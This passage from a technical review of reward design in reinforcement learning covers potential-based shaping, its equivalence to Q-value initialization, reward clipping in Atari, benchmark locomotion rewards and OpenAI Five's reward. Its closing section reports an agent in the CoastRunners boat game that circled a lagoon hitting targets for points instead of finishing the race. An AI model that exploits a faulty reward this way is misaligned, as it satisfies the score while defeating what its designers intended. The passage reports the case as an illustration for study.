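The proof uses a task reward constructed to suit $F$, and a designer with a particular task may never meet such a reward. Suppose the designer of the maze adds a second reward of 1 for entering G. This $F$ is not potential-based, but it only doubles every return, so the best policy stays the same. The same $F$ would be harmful in a maze where entering G gives a reward of −0.5 and the agent should stay away, because entering would now give a total of 0.5.

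Ng, Harada and Russell allowed for such exceptions. Their abstract says that other transformations may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". It also mentions the positive linear transformation, such as doubling every reward, as a harmless change familiar from utility theory. *Robusta* relies on a similar exception. Its main theorem concerns undiscounted tasks in which the shaping rewards over an episode always add up to the task reward, so each policy's return doubles. *Robusta* also warns that some of its tuning tricks, such as cutting off large shaping rewards, may break the theorem's guarantee.

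The necessity half of the theorem is that only potential-based shaping is safe for all transition probabilities. Bahrpeyma reports that people sometimes misread this as meaning that all useful shaping has to be potential-based. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts, Russell and colleagues, 2022) characterises, for a given task, all the changes to the reward that preserve the task's optimal policies.

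The 1999 result assumes that the designer knows nothing about the transitions, so any action might lead from any state to any other. This is an odd assumption for a maze, where the agent can't jump from one end to the other. Jenner and colleagues proved that a much weaker assumption is enough. They let the designer rule out some transitions in advance, and required only that, where two different next states are possible, the agent could have separate actions leading to them. Potential-based shaping with a bounded potential is still the only added reward that is safe for every task reward. Knowing that the task takes place on a grid, but not where the walls are, therefore doesn't make any other form safe. Knowing something about the task reward can, as in the maze with the doubled goal.

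### The grid experiments

Ng, Harada and Russell tested two ways of guessing $V^*$, one based on distance and the other on subgoals. The first experiment used a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step gave a reward of $-1$, and there was no discounting. A move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Because of the random moves, even a policy that always heads away from the goal eventually reaches it, so the grid meets the condition for undiscounted tasks.

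Their potential, $\Phi_0$, was minus the Manhattan distance to the goal (the number of cells horizontally plus vertically) divided by 0.8. From most cells, an attempt to move towards the goal brings the agent about 0.8 of a cell closer on average, because the random moves mostly cancel out. Dividing the distance by 0.8 therefore estimates how many steps remain, and each step gives a reward of −1. On a ten-by-ten grid, the start is 18 cells from the goal and has a potential of −22.5.

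They also ran the experiment with half of $\Phi_0$, which underestimates the remaining steps by a factor of two. A little arithmetic shows what each version adds. In a cell where two of the four directions lead closer to the goal and two lead away, the average reward for a single attempted move is:

| Potential | Attempt towards the goal | Attempt away from it |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 |
| $0.5\,\Phi_0$ | −0.5 | −1.5 |
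| $\Phi_0$ | 0 | −2 |

Without shaping, the agent can't learn from a single move which way to go. Shaping with half of $\Phi_0$ is enough to separate good moves from bad ones, and using all of $\Phi_0$ doubles the difference. The 0 in the last row is what one would expect from a potential close to $V^*$.

In the second experiment, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. A potential has to be a function of the state, and the agent's position doesn't reveal which flags it has collected, so the experimenters added that information to the state. Their potential was

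$$\Phi_0(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

where $n$ is the number of subgoals the agent has reached and $t$ is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. The formula treats the four flags and the goal as five equal stages and, by subtracting 0.5, assumes that the agent is halfway through the current one. If $t$ is a fixed estimate of 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag, to −28, −20, −12 and finally −4. Between flags it stays level, so the agent gets no hint about which way to walk. The experimenters also tried a second potential, $\Phi_1$, which was a more finely tuned estimate.

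They concluded that potentials of these kinds can substantially reduce learning time. The distance potential has also worked in a task that never ends. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) used minus the distance to the goal as the potential on a six-by-six grid with a reward of 100 in one cell. Its learning algorithm, R-learning, maximises the average reward per step. Agents with the distance potential outperformed agents without shaping and did about as well as agents whose potential was generated automatically from a formal piece of advice.

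These are favourable cases because the designers knew where the goal was and could estimate the remaining steps with simple arithmetic. In the maze with the wall, a distance potential would mislead the agent, as would a reward for reducing the straight-line distance. The theorem guarantees that the route around the wall would still be optimal, but the agent would have to discover it while the shaping reward steered it away from that route.

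## 2003 to 2008: what potential-based shaping does to a learner

The 1999 theorem covers which policies are best, but not what a learner does before it finds one. Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for a learner with a table of Q-values, potential-based shaping is equivalent to choosing the table's starting values.

Suppose one Q-learning agent starts with a table of zeros and receives the shaping reward in addition to the task reward. A second agent receives only the task reward, but each of its entries $Q'(s,a)$ starts at $\Phi(s)$. If both go through the same experiences, their tables change by the same amounts at every step.

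### The proof and a worked example

The proof is by induction. The claim is that the second agent's entry always equals the first agent's entry plus the potential of the state:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)$$

This is true at the start, when $Q$ is zero everywhere. Suppose it is still true when both agents take action $a$ in state $s$, receive task reward $r$ and arrive in $s'$. Q-learning moves the entry by a fraction $\alpha$ of an error, the gap between the new estimate and the old one. For the agent without shaping, the error is

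$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q'(s',a') - Q'(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \bigl[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\bigr] - Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

As in the proof of the 1999 theorem, $\Phi(s')$ can move outside the maximum:

$$r + \bigl[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\bigr] + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

The bracket is the shaping reward, so this is also the shaped agent's error. Both entries therefore change by the same amount and the difference between them stays at $\Phi(s)$, so the claim still holds after the step. Wiewiora's version is slightly more general, because the shaped agent can start from any table as long as the other agent starts from that table plus $\Phi$.

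In the row of three states before a goal worth 1, suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the designer guesses potentials of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. On the first step forward, the shaped agent receives 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.13. Its table is all zeros, so its error is 0.13. The other agent receives nothing, but it moves from a state it values at 0.5 to one it values at 0.7, or 0.63 after discounting, so its error is also 0.13.

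| Step | Error for both agents | Entry with shaping | Entry without shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state to second | 0.13 | 0 → 0.065 | 0.5 → 0.565 |
| Second state to third | 0.11 | 0 → 0.055 | 0.7 → 0.755 |
| Third state to goal | 0.1 | 0 → 0.05 | 0.9 → 0.95 |
| First to second, next episode | 0.1145 | 0.065 → 0.122 | 0.565 → 0.622 |

The third row relies on the goal having potential 0. A Q-learner fixes the goal's value at zero, so the two errors would differ if the goal had any other potential.

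The agents can still behave differently after equal updates, because their tables hold different values. They behave alike if their rule for choosing actions depends only on the differences between the action values in a state, which Wiewiora calls an "advantage-based" policy. Always taking the highest-valued action is one such rule. Others are ε-greedy, which does the same except for a small share of random moves, and softmax, which chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their values. Choosing actions with probability proportional to the values themselves depends on more than the differences. With values of 1 and 3, an agent using that rule would take the better action 75% of the time, but adding a potential of 10 to both would reduce this to 54%.

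The result extends to Sarsa and to methods that spread each update back over recent steps, like the one Randløv and Alstrøm used for the bicycle.

### A starting guess can be too high or too low

All the information that shaping gives an agent during training was already in $\Phi$ before training began. For tasks with a finite list of states, Wiewiora therefore advises initializing the value table with the potentials and leaving the reward unchanged. A designer who does both in effect gives the agent initial value estimates of $2\Phi$.

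This complicates the claim that researchers have worked on the learner and neglected the reward. For an agent that stores its values in a table, potential-based shaping changes both the reward and the learner, so a paper on starting values may be about the same thing as a paper on shaping.

The equivalence also explains why Koenig and Simmons found in 1996 that either a penalty for every action or a change in starting values could make a search for a goal tractable. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that adding a constant $c$ to every reward is the same as shaping with a constant potential of $c/(\gamma - 1)$, except at terminal states. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a penalty of −1, the potential is 10, and each step adds a shaping reward of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. So until the agent in the maze first enters G, the penalty has the same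 effect as starting every entry at 10, far above anything the agent can earn in the maze.

Drawing on the same work, Wiewiora warned that an agent whose Q-values start below their optimal values may need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the task to first reach the goal. In tasks without randomness, the number grows only polynomially if the Q-values start too high. A potential that underrates states can therefore slow learning even though it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

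In the ten-by-ten grid from the 1999 experiments, every move gave a reward of −1, and the experimenters estimated the start's value at about −22.5. A table initialized to zero is therefore very optimistic. Shaping with half the distance potential is like lowering the start's initial entries to −11.25, and shaping with the full potential is like lowering them to −22.5. If the tables did start at zero, shaping helped by making the agent less optimistic, so it did not have to test cells in the wrong direction.

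Even a perfect potential does little for an agent whose table starts at the wrong values. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* reports that in a 25-by-25 grid with $\Phi = V^*$, agents whose tables started at 0 converged quickly, while those that started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. By Wiewiora's theorem, starting at 1 or −1 was equivalent to overrating or underrating every state by 1. An agent that overrates a state tries every action there. If it underrates the state, the first action it tries may look better than the rest even if it is a mistake, and the agent then repeats it.

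### What is left for shaping to do

The proof compares two tables entry by entry, but a neural network calculates values from weights that many states share, so an update for one state changes the values of others. Grzes and Kudenko (2009), in *Learning Shaping Rewards in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, note that it isn't obvious how to give such a network chosen starting values, whereas adding a shaping reward is easy. They also note that training would quickly change the starting values, while the shaping reward continues throughout. This second advantage doesn't exist for a table, where the two methods always produce the same updates, but it can exist for a network, because training in one part of a task may spoil the starting values for parts the agent hasn't visited yet.

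The designer can restore the match by adding $\Phi(s)$ permanently to the network's output and training only the rest. The algebra of the proof then works with the network's output in place of the table entry, as long as nothing else in training affects the two agents differently. Rescaling rewards during training would affect them differently, and Bahrpeyma lists reward normalisation among the features of current systems that affect whether the guarantees hold.

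Shaping is also useful when the potential depends on something the agent can't represent. Wiewiora suggested that an agent with a restricted representation of its state might benefit, but left the analysis to others. For example, the agents that Khabibullaev and Dandekar later trained on the lava grid had a potential that came from a full map they couldn't see. Two places that looked identical to an agent could have different potentials, so starting values based on what it saw could not have carried the same information.

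### Advice about actions

A potential on states can't directly indicate which action to take. The agent has to try an action and see whether it leads to a state with a higher potential. Often the designer already knows which action is better, for instance that the cart should move in the direction the pole is leaning.

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the method in 2003 to potentials $\Phi(s,a)$ that depend on both state and action. They proposed two ways of turning such a potential into a reward. In look-ahead advice, the agent receives

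$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$$

where $a'$ is the next action. Over an unending run with bounded potentials, these rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0,a_0)$. With a potential on states alone, the leftover term depended only on where the agent started. Here it depends on the first action too, and the agent chooses that. Each action's value falls by its own potential, so the more strongly the designer recommends an action, the worse it looks.

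In the row of three states, going forward from the second state is worth 0.9 and going back is worth 0.729. If the designer gives "forward" a potential of 0.5 and "back" a potential of 0, shaping lowers the value of forward to 0.4 and leaves back at 0.729. An agent that picks the action with the higher value then goes back, even though the designer's potentials correctly favored going forward.

With look-ahead advice, the agent must therefore choose the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + \Phi(s,a)$ rather than the highest $Q(s,a)$. Adding $\Phi$ brings the value for forward back to 0.9. The advice also works immediately, because an agent with a table of zeros compares 0.5 with 0 and goes forward on its first visit. By the same induction as before, this agent behaves exactly like an unshaped one whose table entries start at $\Phi(s,a)$.

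Look-back advice uses the previous step instead of the next one:

$$F = \Phi(s_t,a_t) - \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\Phi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

The agent receives a bonus for taking a recommended action and a deduction one step later. If the potential is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the bonus is 0.5 and the deduction is about 0.556, which is equivalent to 0.5 after discounting. In a run that never ends, the bonuses and deductions cancel. The deduction at each step depends on the agent's previous action and not on its current choice, so the agent can still pick the action with the highest Q-value as usual.

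The drawback is that the reward for a step depends on how the agent got there. An ordinary Q-table doesn't record the previous step, so each entry mixes visits with different deductions. The cancellation is exact only if the agent treats the previous state and action as part of its current state. Look-back advice also has no effect on an action until the agent has tried it. The three researchers gave theoretical and experimental reasons for preferring one form or the other, depending on the potential.

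### The reward horizon

None of this explains why shaping should speed up learning in general. In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) complained that earlier researchers, including Ng, Harada and Russell, had shown faster learning only by experiment. They attributed the speedup to a shorter "reward horizon", the number of decisions an agent has to make before it gets accurate feedback.

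A task has a reward horizon of $H$ if, from every state that an optimal policy visits, an agent can find the best first move by looking only at the rewards of the next $H$ steps. An agent needs many trials to tell two plans apart if their average returns are close and each plan's return varies a lot from run to run, so the definition also limits the ratio of this variation to the difference in averages.

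In the earlier maze, with a reward only at G, the horizon is ten because the agent needs at least ten moves from the start to earn anything. The dense reward for each step along the passage cuts the horizon to one.

A potential equal to minus the straight-line distance to G hardly helps. The total shaping reward over a stretch of moves depends only on where the stretch begins and ends. The start is two cells from G, and an agent that goes round the wall doesn't get closer than two cells until its ninth move. Over fewer than nine moves, bumping into the wall at the start looks at least as good, so the horizon is nine.

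To show why the horizon matters, Laud and DeJong designed an algorithm that uses it directly. When the agent reaches a state that has no fixed action, it tries every plan that fits within the horizon, repeating each one enough times for its average to be reliable. It then fixes the first action of the best plan and marks the state as "known". As early states become known, the agent reaches later states more often and fixes actions for those too. It stops after enough consecutive episodes with only known states.

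Learning with a longer reward horizon takes more episodes mostly because there are more possible plans. With four possible moves and no randomness, there are four plans of one move, about 262,000 of nine and $4^{10}$, or about a million, of ten. Laud and DeJong's bound on the number of episodes therefore grows exponentially with the reward horizon. It grows only slightly faster than linearly with the number of states the agent has to learn about, which they call the critical region, and doesn't depend on the total number of states in the task. In a ten-by-ten grid without random moves, a shortest path between opposite corners passes through 19 of the 100 cells, and the agent can ignore the rest.

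The bound doesn't depend directly on the total number of states, but it can still grow with the size of the task. It also increases with the square of the longest possible episode length, and in inverse proportion to the chance of reaching the least accessible state in the critical region. Larger tasks can have longer episodes and make that state harder to reach. The algorithm also requires the horizon in advance, and the proof doesn't cover ordinary Q-learning.

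For that, Laud and DeJong ran an experiment with the simulated two-legged walker from their earlier work. The walker learned by Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration, and its task was to walk as far as possible in about 30 actions. They took a shaping reward that already worked well and delayed it, giving its average after every five or fifteen actions instead of giving the reward after each one. They averaged each result over ten runs.

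| When the walker received the shaping reward | Episodes before it averaged 11 metres |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| After every five actions | 2,700 |
| After every fifteen actions | 4,500 |
| Never | 7,000 |

The theory predicts this order. But because the shaping reward was an average instead of a total, a walker rewarded every five actions received only about a fifth as much for the same movements. Some of the slowdown may therefore come from the smaller reward rather than the delay.

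The horizon can't fully explain learning speed either. Koenig and Simmons's penalty of −1 per move makes the search tractable, yet it leaves the maze's horizon at ten, because all sequences of nine moves from the start receive the same total reward. To predict the effect of a shaping reward, a designer has to consider both how soon it separates good moves from bad ones and how it compares with the agent's starting values.

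### Shaping for an agent that builds a model

Unlike a Q-learning agent, a model-based agent estimates transition probabilities and rewards from experience and then plans with those estimates. Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov (2008), in *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out to combine a learned model with background knowledge expressed as a potential, two ways of reducing the experience an agent needs.

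They worked with an algorithm called R-max, which counts how often it has tried each action in each state. Until the count reaches a set number $m$, it treats the action as unknown and assumes it leads to the highest possible return. Once the count reaches $m$, it replaces this assumption with the averages it has observed and plans again from scratch. The agent always follows its current plan, which takes it either to good rewards or to something unknown. This optimism about unknown actions is the basis of a guarantee that the number of poor decisions grows only polynomially with the size of the task.

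R-max solves its model completely each time, so a starting guess does not help it plan. By the 1999 theorem, shaping does not change the solution in the known part of the task. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, explains that shaping can affect R-max only through the unknown states, where the plan stops as it would at a terminal state. If the agent reaches its first unknown state $s_N$ after $N$ steps, the shaping rewards add $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$ to the planned return. The agent can choose which unknown state to head for, so $\Phi(s_N)$ influences where it explores.

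If the potential underrates an unknown state, the agent might never visit it and so never collect the data that would correct the mistake. Asmuth and colleagues therefore required the potential to be optimistic, with $\Phi(s) \ge V^*(s)$ in every state, and proved that R-max then keeps its guarantee. They called such a potential admissible, after the search heuristics that never overestimate the distance to a goal. The 1999 theorem concerns only the optimal policy and has no such condition.

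Optimistic potentials are fairly easy to get in a maze. Grzes and Kudenko calculated each state's value as if there were no walls and every action had its expected effect. Removing obstacles can only make the goal easier to reach, so the result is never too low. In the small maze, the start would be two moves from G and worth 0.9, when its true value is about 0.39. This potential sends the agent into the wall, but after $m$ attempts at each blocked move, R-max models the move as failing and plans around it. Grzes and Kudenko also updated the potential as the agent discovered walls, with a safeguard in case the updates made it too pessimistic. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim later applied the same idea to recorded data, which they used to calculate an upper bound on each state's value as its potential.

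Nine years after the R-max paper, Grześ found a mistake in its derivation. Asmuth and colleagues had counted the assumed value of the unknown state once too often in the shaped return. Grześ removed the extra term and proved that R-max stays optimistic if the potential is zero or more in every unknown state and exactly zero in known terminal states. In other known states it can be anything. In the maze, where the highest possible return is 1, the agent would value unknown cells with potentials of 0.2 and 0.5 at 1.2 and 1.5. Both values are higher than any return it could actually get, and it prefers the second cell if the two are equally far away.

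Grześ presents this as a relaxation, which it is for tasks like the maze, because a designer no longer needs an upper bound on the true values. But it is stricter for the unknown states when every move has a negative reward and the true values are negative. For example, half the distance potential from the 1999 grid is above the true values, as Asmuth and colleagues required, but below zero.

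## 2009 to 2020: reward as a research question and as a fixed setting

Potential-based shaping starts from a task reward and restricts what a designer may add to it. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) dropped this restriction. They let an agent learn from any reward function and judged the function by how well the agent then did on a separate measure called fitness.

The idea comes from evolution. Natural selection favours animals that leave offspring, but an animal learns from things like hunger, thirst and curiosity, which tend to lead to offspring but don't always. Singh and his co-authors pointed out that reinforcement learning algorithms work the same way wherever the reward comes from. This makes the algorithms general but leaves open what a good reward is.

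### The optimal reward problem

Their definition needs a learning agent, a set of candidate reward functions, a range of environments and a fitness function $F$ that scores the agent's whole lifetime. The optimal reward function is

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[F(h)\bigr]$$

where $h$ is everything that happens to the agent while it learns from $r$ in a randomly drawn environment. Fitness includes the agent's early mistakes, so a reward that leads to a perfect policy too late can lose to one that leads quickly to a decent policy. And because $h$ depends on the learner, the best reward for one algorithm may not be the best for another.

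They tried this on a six-by-six grid called Hungry Thirsty, which Booth, Knox and colleagues later adapted in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* to study how experts write rewards. Barriers with gaps divide the grid into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, and both stay there for the agent's lifetime. The agent can move, eat or drink. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and eating stops its hunger for one step. After a drink, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. Fitness rises by 1 for every step on which the agent isn't hungry, and drinking doesn't raise it directly.

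A reward function here is just four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues compared 3,240 of them, using a Q-learning agent with a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The best was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5]:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the top row matters most. While the agent is hungry, a drink raises its reward by 0.04 per step for about ten steps on average, or about 0.4 in total. But an agent that never leaves the water still loses 0.01 on most steps, and only eating brings it a positive reward. Fitness peaked with this 0.04 difference, and some other rewards made not being thirsty so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough.

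The obvious reward, a positive number for not being hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suspected that an agent whose Q-table started near zero needed negative rewards to explore well, like the penalty per move that Koenig and Simmons had studied. That can't be the whole explanation, because the search also included rewards that were negative when the agent was hungry, and the best of those that ignored thirst still did worse than rewards that penalized thirst.

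The winning reward is not potential-based. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that stays in the same state would receive −0.01 times its potential on each step, so rewards of −0.05 and −0.01 would imply potentials of 5 and 1. Drinking would then have to give a reward of about −4, but no step gives less than −0.05. The 1999 theorem therefore provides no guarantee for this reward, and the evidence that it works comes from the search itself.

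In a second experiment, the food was in two boxes. The agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step lifetime, so an agent rewarded only for eating couldn't learn anything about boxes during that time. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalized a half-open box less than a closed one, so the agent practised opening empty boxes and was ready when the food appeared.

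### Why a different reward can help

*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011), a doctoral thesis supervised by Singh and Lewis, explains why an agent could do better at a task by pursuing something else. Designers usually use one reward function both to evaluate the agent and to guide its learning. Sorg separated these uses into a designer's reward and an agent's reward.

The best possible agent, with no limits on memory or computing power, does as well as any agent can when given the designer's reward, so no other reward could improve its performance. Real agents have limits and fall short of this, and a different reward can make up some of the shortfall. Choosing from a set of candidate rewards can't make performance worse, provided that the set includes the designer's own reward and the designer finds the best one.

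This follows almost directly from the definitions, and it doesn't show how much of the shortfall a reward can recover. In one of Sorg's experiments, a simulated bird looks for worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can't see the worm until reaching it and doesn't remember where it has looked. It learns a model of its world and can plan any number of steps ahead, but the model wrongly predicts that a worm might be nearby even when the bird has just checked there. With the designer's reward of 1 per worm, the bird gets stuck checking the same place.

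Sorg added a bonus of $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in what looked like the same situation. The bonus is 0 for an immediate repeat, 0.5 after two steps and 0.99 after a hundred. Unlike many novelty bonuses, some of which come with guarantees about learning time, it doesn't fade with experience, because the bird always has to keep looking. Sorg then searched for the best weights and found 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for the bonus. These are the averages over 200 runs of 200,000 steps, converted to worms:

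| Agent | Worms per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Designer's reward | about 1 |
| Random moves | 600 |
| Best weights found, with the bonus | 7,450 |
| Designer's reward, and a memory of where it has looked | 11,530 |

The bird with the designer's reward did far worse than one that moved at random. The best reward was much larger for doing something the bird hadn't done lately than for eating, but the bird with that reward still ate about 65% as many worms as one with a memory. A designer who could give the bird a memory would get better results from that than from changing the reward.

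A companion experiment let the bird see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. The bird never needed to plan more than eight steps ahead, and when it could plan that far, no other reward beat the designer's. When it couldn't plan at all, it moved at random whatever the reward. With one to seven steps of planning, a better reward helped, in some cases as much as two extra steps would have.

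The best reward can even reverse the designer's preferences, and a reward tuned for one lifetime can be badly wrong for a longer one. In another of Sorg's tasks, the designer values a fish at 1 and a worm at 0.04, but to catch a fish the agent has to carry a worm to the pond without eating it. Learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps. For lifetimes between about 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward heavily penalised eating fish, because the agent would not have had time to make up for what it lost while learning. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward favoured fish and penalised eating worms.

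Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy, but a limited agent may never reach that policy. Sorg found that for some agents the best potential-based reward is worse than the best reward of any kind. However, finding the best reward can take a lot of computation. In Hungry Thirsty, testing each of the 3,240 candidate rewards for just one lifetime takes 243 million steps, more than 3,000 times as many as a single agent has to learn in. Evolution can spread such a search over many generations, but a designer who wants one good policy may prefer to use the steps for training. Sorg developed a less demanding method that adjusts the reward during the agent's lifetime. This method still needs a designer's reward as its objective, and Sorg assumed that the designer already knew that reward.

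### Atari games

Deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks to estimate values or choose actions, became popular soon afterwards. Several of its best-known papers studied how well an algorithm could learn from a reward fixed in advance.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same kind of network on seven Atari 2600 video games, using only the screen image and the score. The reward was the change in score. Across the wider Atari collection, the highest possible scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). To keep the same settings for every game despite such differences, Mnih and colleagues "clipped" the rewards during training, turning every positive reward into 1 and every negative reward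 into −1. They evaluated the agents on the real scores.

Mnih and colleagues explain clipping in four sentences of the main text. They write that it limits the size of the network's errors and lets one learning rate work for several games, but could hurt performance because the agent can't tell a large reward from a small one. In Sorg's terms, the agent's reward differs from the designer's. But Mnih and colleagues wanted a reward that suited the optimizer, rather than the one that would teach each game best, and they applied the same rule to all seven games.

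Clipping can be harmful. According to *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man earns at least 100 points and eating a pellet earns 25. With clipping, each earns 1, so an agent choosing between one ghost and two pellets would choose the pellets and lose at least 50 points. The paper proposed Pop-Art, a change to the learning algorithm that keeps updates to a manageable size without clipping, so the agent can learn from the true scores.

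Reward clipping nevertheless remains in use. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trains on rewards of −1, 0 and 1 but reports the raw scores, and it gives the details in an appendix.

### Simulated walkers

Atari games come with a score, but researchers have to write the reward for a simulated body that learns to walk. It usually combines forward speed, a penalty for effort and sometimes a bonus for staying upright. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) gives its reward formulas under "task details". Its two-legged walker gets a constant bonus of 0.2 on every step, and the paper explains in one sentence that without the bonus, the penalties might teach the agent to end the episode as fast as possible by falling over. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) describes its rewards in a paragraph near the end but doesn't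 give the coefficients.

Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, turned such tasks into a standard set of 31. Their main text says that the goal in all the locomotion tasks is to move forward as quickly as possible. The formulas are in the supplement. Each body earns its forward speed, minus a weight times the squared size of its action, plus any bonus:

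| Body | Weight on effort | Bonus per step |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.005 | none |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.005 | 1 |
| Walker (two legs) | 0.005 | none |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.05 | none |
| Ant (four legs) | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Humanoid | 0.0005 | 0.2 |

The ant and the humanoid also receive a small penalty for hard contact with the ground, and the humanoid receives another for drifting off course. Duan and colleagues don't explain why the hopper gets a bonus of 1 per step and the walker gets nothing, or why the effort penalty is ten times larger for the Half-Cheetah than for the others with legs like the hopper's. These numbers aren't trivial. Ignoring effort, a hopper that stands still for a full episode of 500 steps earns 500, the same as one that hops forward at a speed of 1 and falls over halfway through.

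They put much more effort into tuning the algorithms. For most of them, they ran a grid search over settings on selected tasks, with five random seeds per setting, and published the ranges searched and the best values. They report no such search for the reward. They did know that the reward affected how hard the tasks were, because they warn in the main text that the penalties for effort and falling can trap an agent early in training into standing still or diving forward slowly.

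Keeping a benchmark's reward fixed lets teams compare their results. *dm_control* (2020) explains that the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated bodies, uses a unified reward structure across all its tasks to make learning curves easy to interpret and scores easy to combine. But Duan and colleagues' benchmark measured performance by the total of the same reward that agents trained on, including bonuses and penalties. An agent therefore got credit for staying upright as well as for moving forward, whereas the usual test of a shaping reward excludes the added reward from the score.

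*Learning to Locomote* (2020) tested how much one of these constants matters. In a two-legged walking task from another benchmark, the default bonus for not falling was 1. With a bonus of 0, the agent had great difficulty discovering how to walk. With a bonus of 5, it learned to balance but never took a step. The test covered only one algorithm and one body, but it suggests that whoever chose the default had done some successful reward design that later users of the benchmark did not have to repeat.

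Robotics papers have since started to describe the reward more openly. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, has a section on its reward, which has a main term for matching the commanded speed and a list of weighted penalties.

### OpenAI Five

In April 2019, OpenAI's system OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. The system takes about 20,000 steps per game, so a reward given only for winning would be extremely sparse. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) devotes one paragraph of its main text to the reward. Team members designed the reward at the start of the project from their knowledge of the game, and it worked well enough that they made only minor changes afterwards.

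The weights are in an appendix, with more explanation than the locomotion papers offer. Winning earns 5, destroying one of the enemy's barracks 6, and dying −1. A hero earns 0.006 for each unit of gold and loses 0.15 for each second in the wrong part of the map. Killing an enemy hero carries a penalty of 0.6 because a kill also brings gold and experience, which the team thought already rewarded kills too much.

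The reward for destroying a barracks also starts out higher than the reward for winning the game, but it falls to about 1.3 after half an hour. The researchers multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes played, because heroes late in a game are so powerful that they collect rewards much faster, and the learner would otherwise have concentrated on that stage. The researchers also subtracted the opposing team's average reward, so that neither side could gain unless the other lost.

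The heroes needed to learn to cooperate as well. A setting called team spirit, written $\tau$, mixed each hero's own reward $\rho_i$ with the team's average $\bar\rho$:

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

If one hero earns a reward of 1 and the other four earn nothing, that hero keeps the full reward when $\tau = 0$, and each hero gets 0.2 when $\tau = 1$. OpenAI ultimately wanted $\tau = 1$, since only the team can win, but a low value early in training helped each hero learn which of its own actions had led to reward.

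Berner and colleagues write that they modelled their reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but that the guarantees of potential-based shaping do not apply to it. One reason is that a hero earns reward for gaining gold but isn't penalised for spending or losing it. The bicycle's reward for approaching the goal was one-sided in the same way.

The team also ran a small experiment with a reward only for the result of the game. On their rating scale, random play scores 0, a simple hand-written program about 100, and the version that beat the champions 254. The agent with the sparse reward reached 155, which surprised them, though it learned much more slowly than agents with the shaped reward. They had to lengthen its time horizon from three minutes to an hour, so the reward wasn't the only difference. Still, the result fits their statement that the extra rewards were important for training.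 The experiment doesn't show whether a sparse reward would have caught up in a full-size run, which was too expensive to do just for this comparison. The team says it settled many other large details without full tests for the same reason.

### The boat that circled for points

OpenAI had already seen a game's score fail as a reward. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course, not by making progress around it. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

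The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it crashed into other boats, repeatedly caught fire and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

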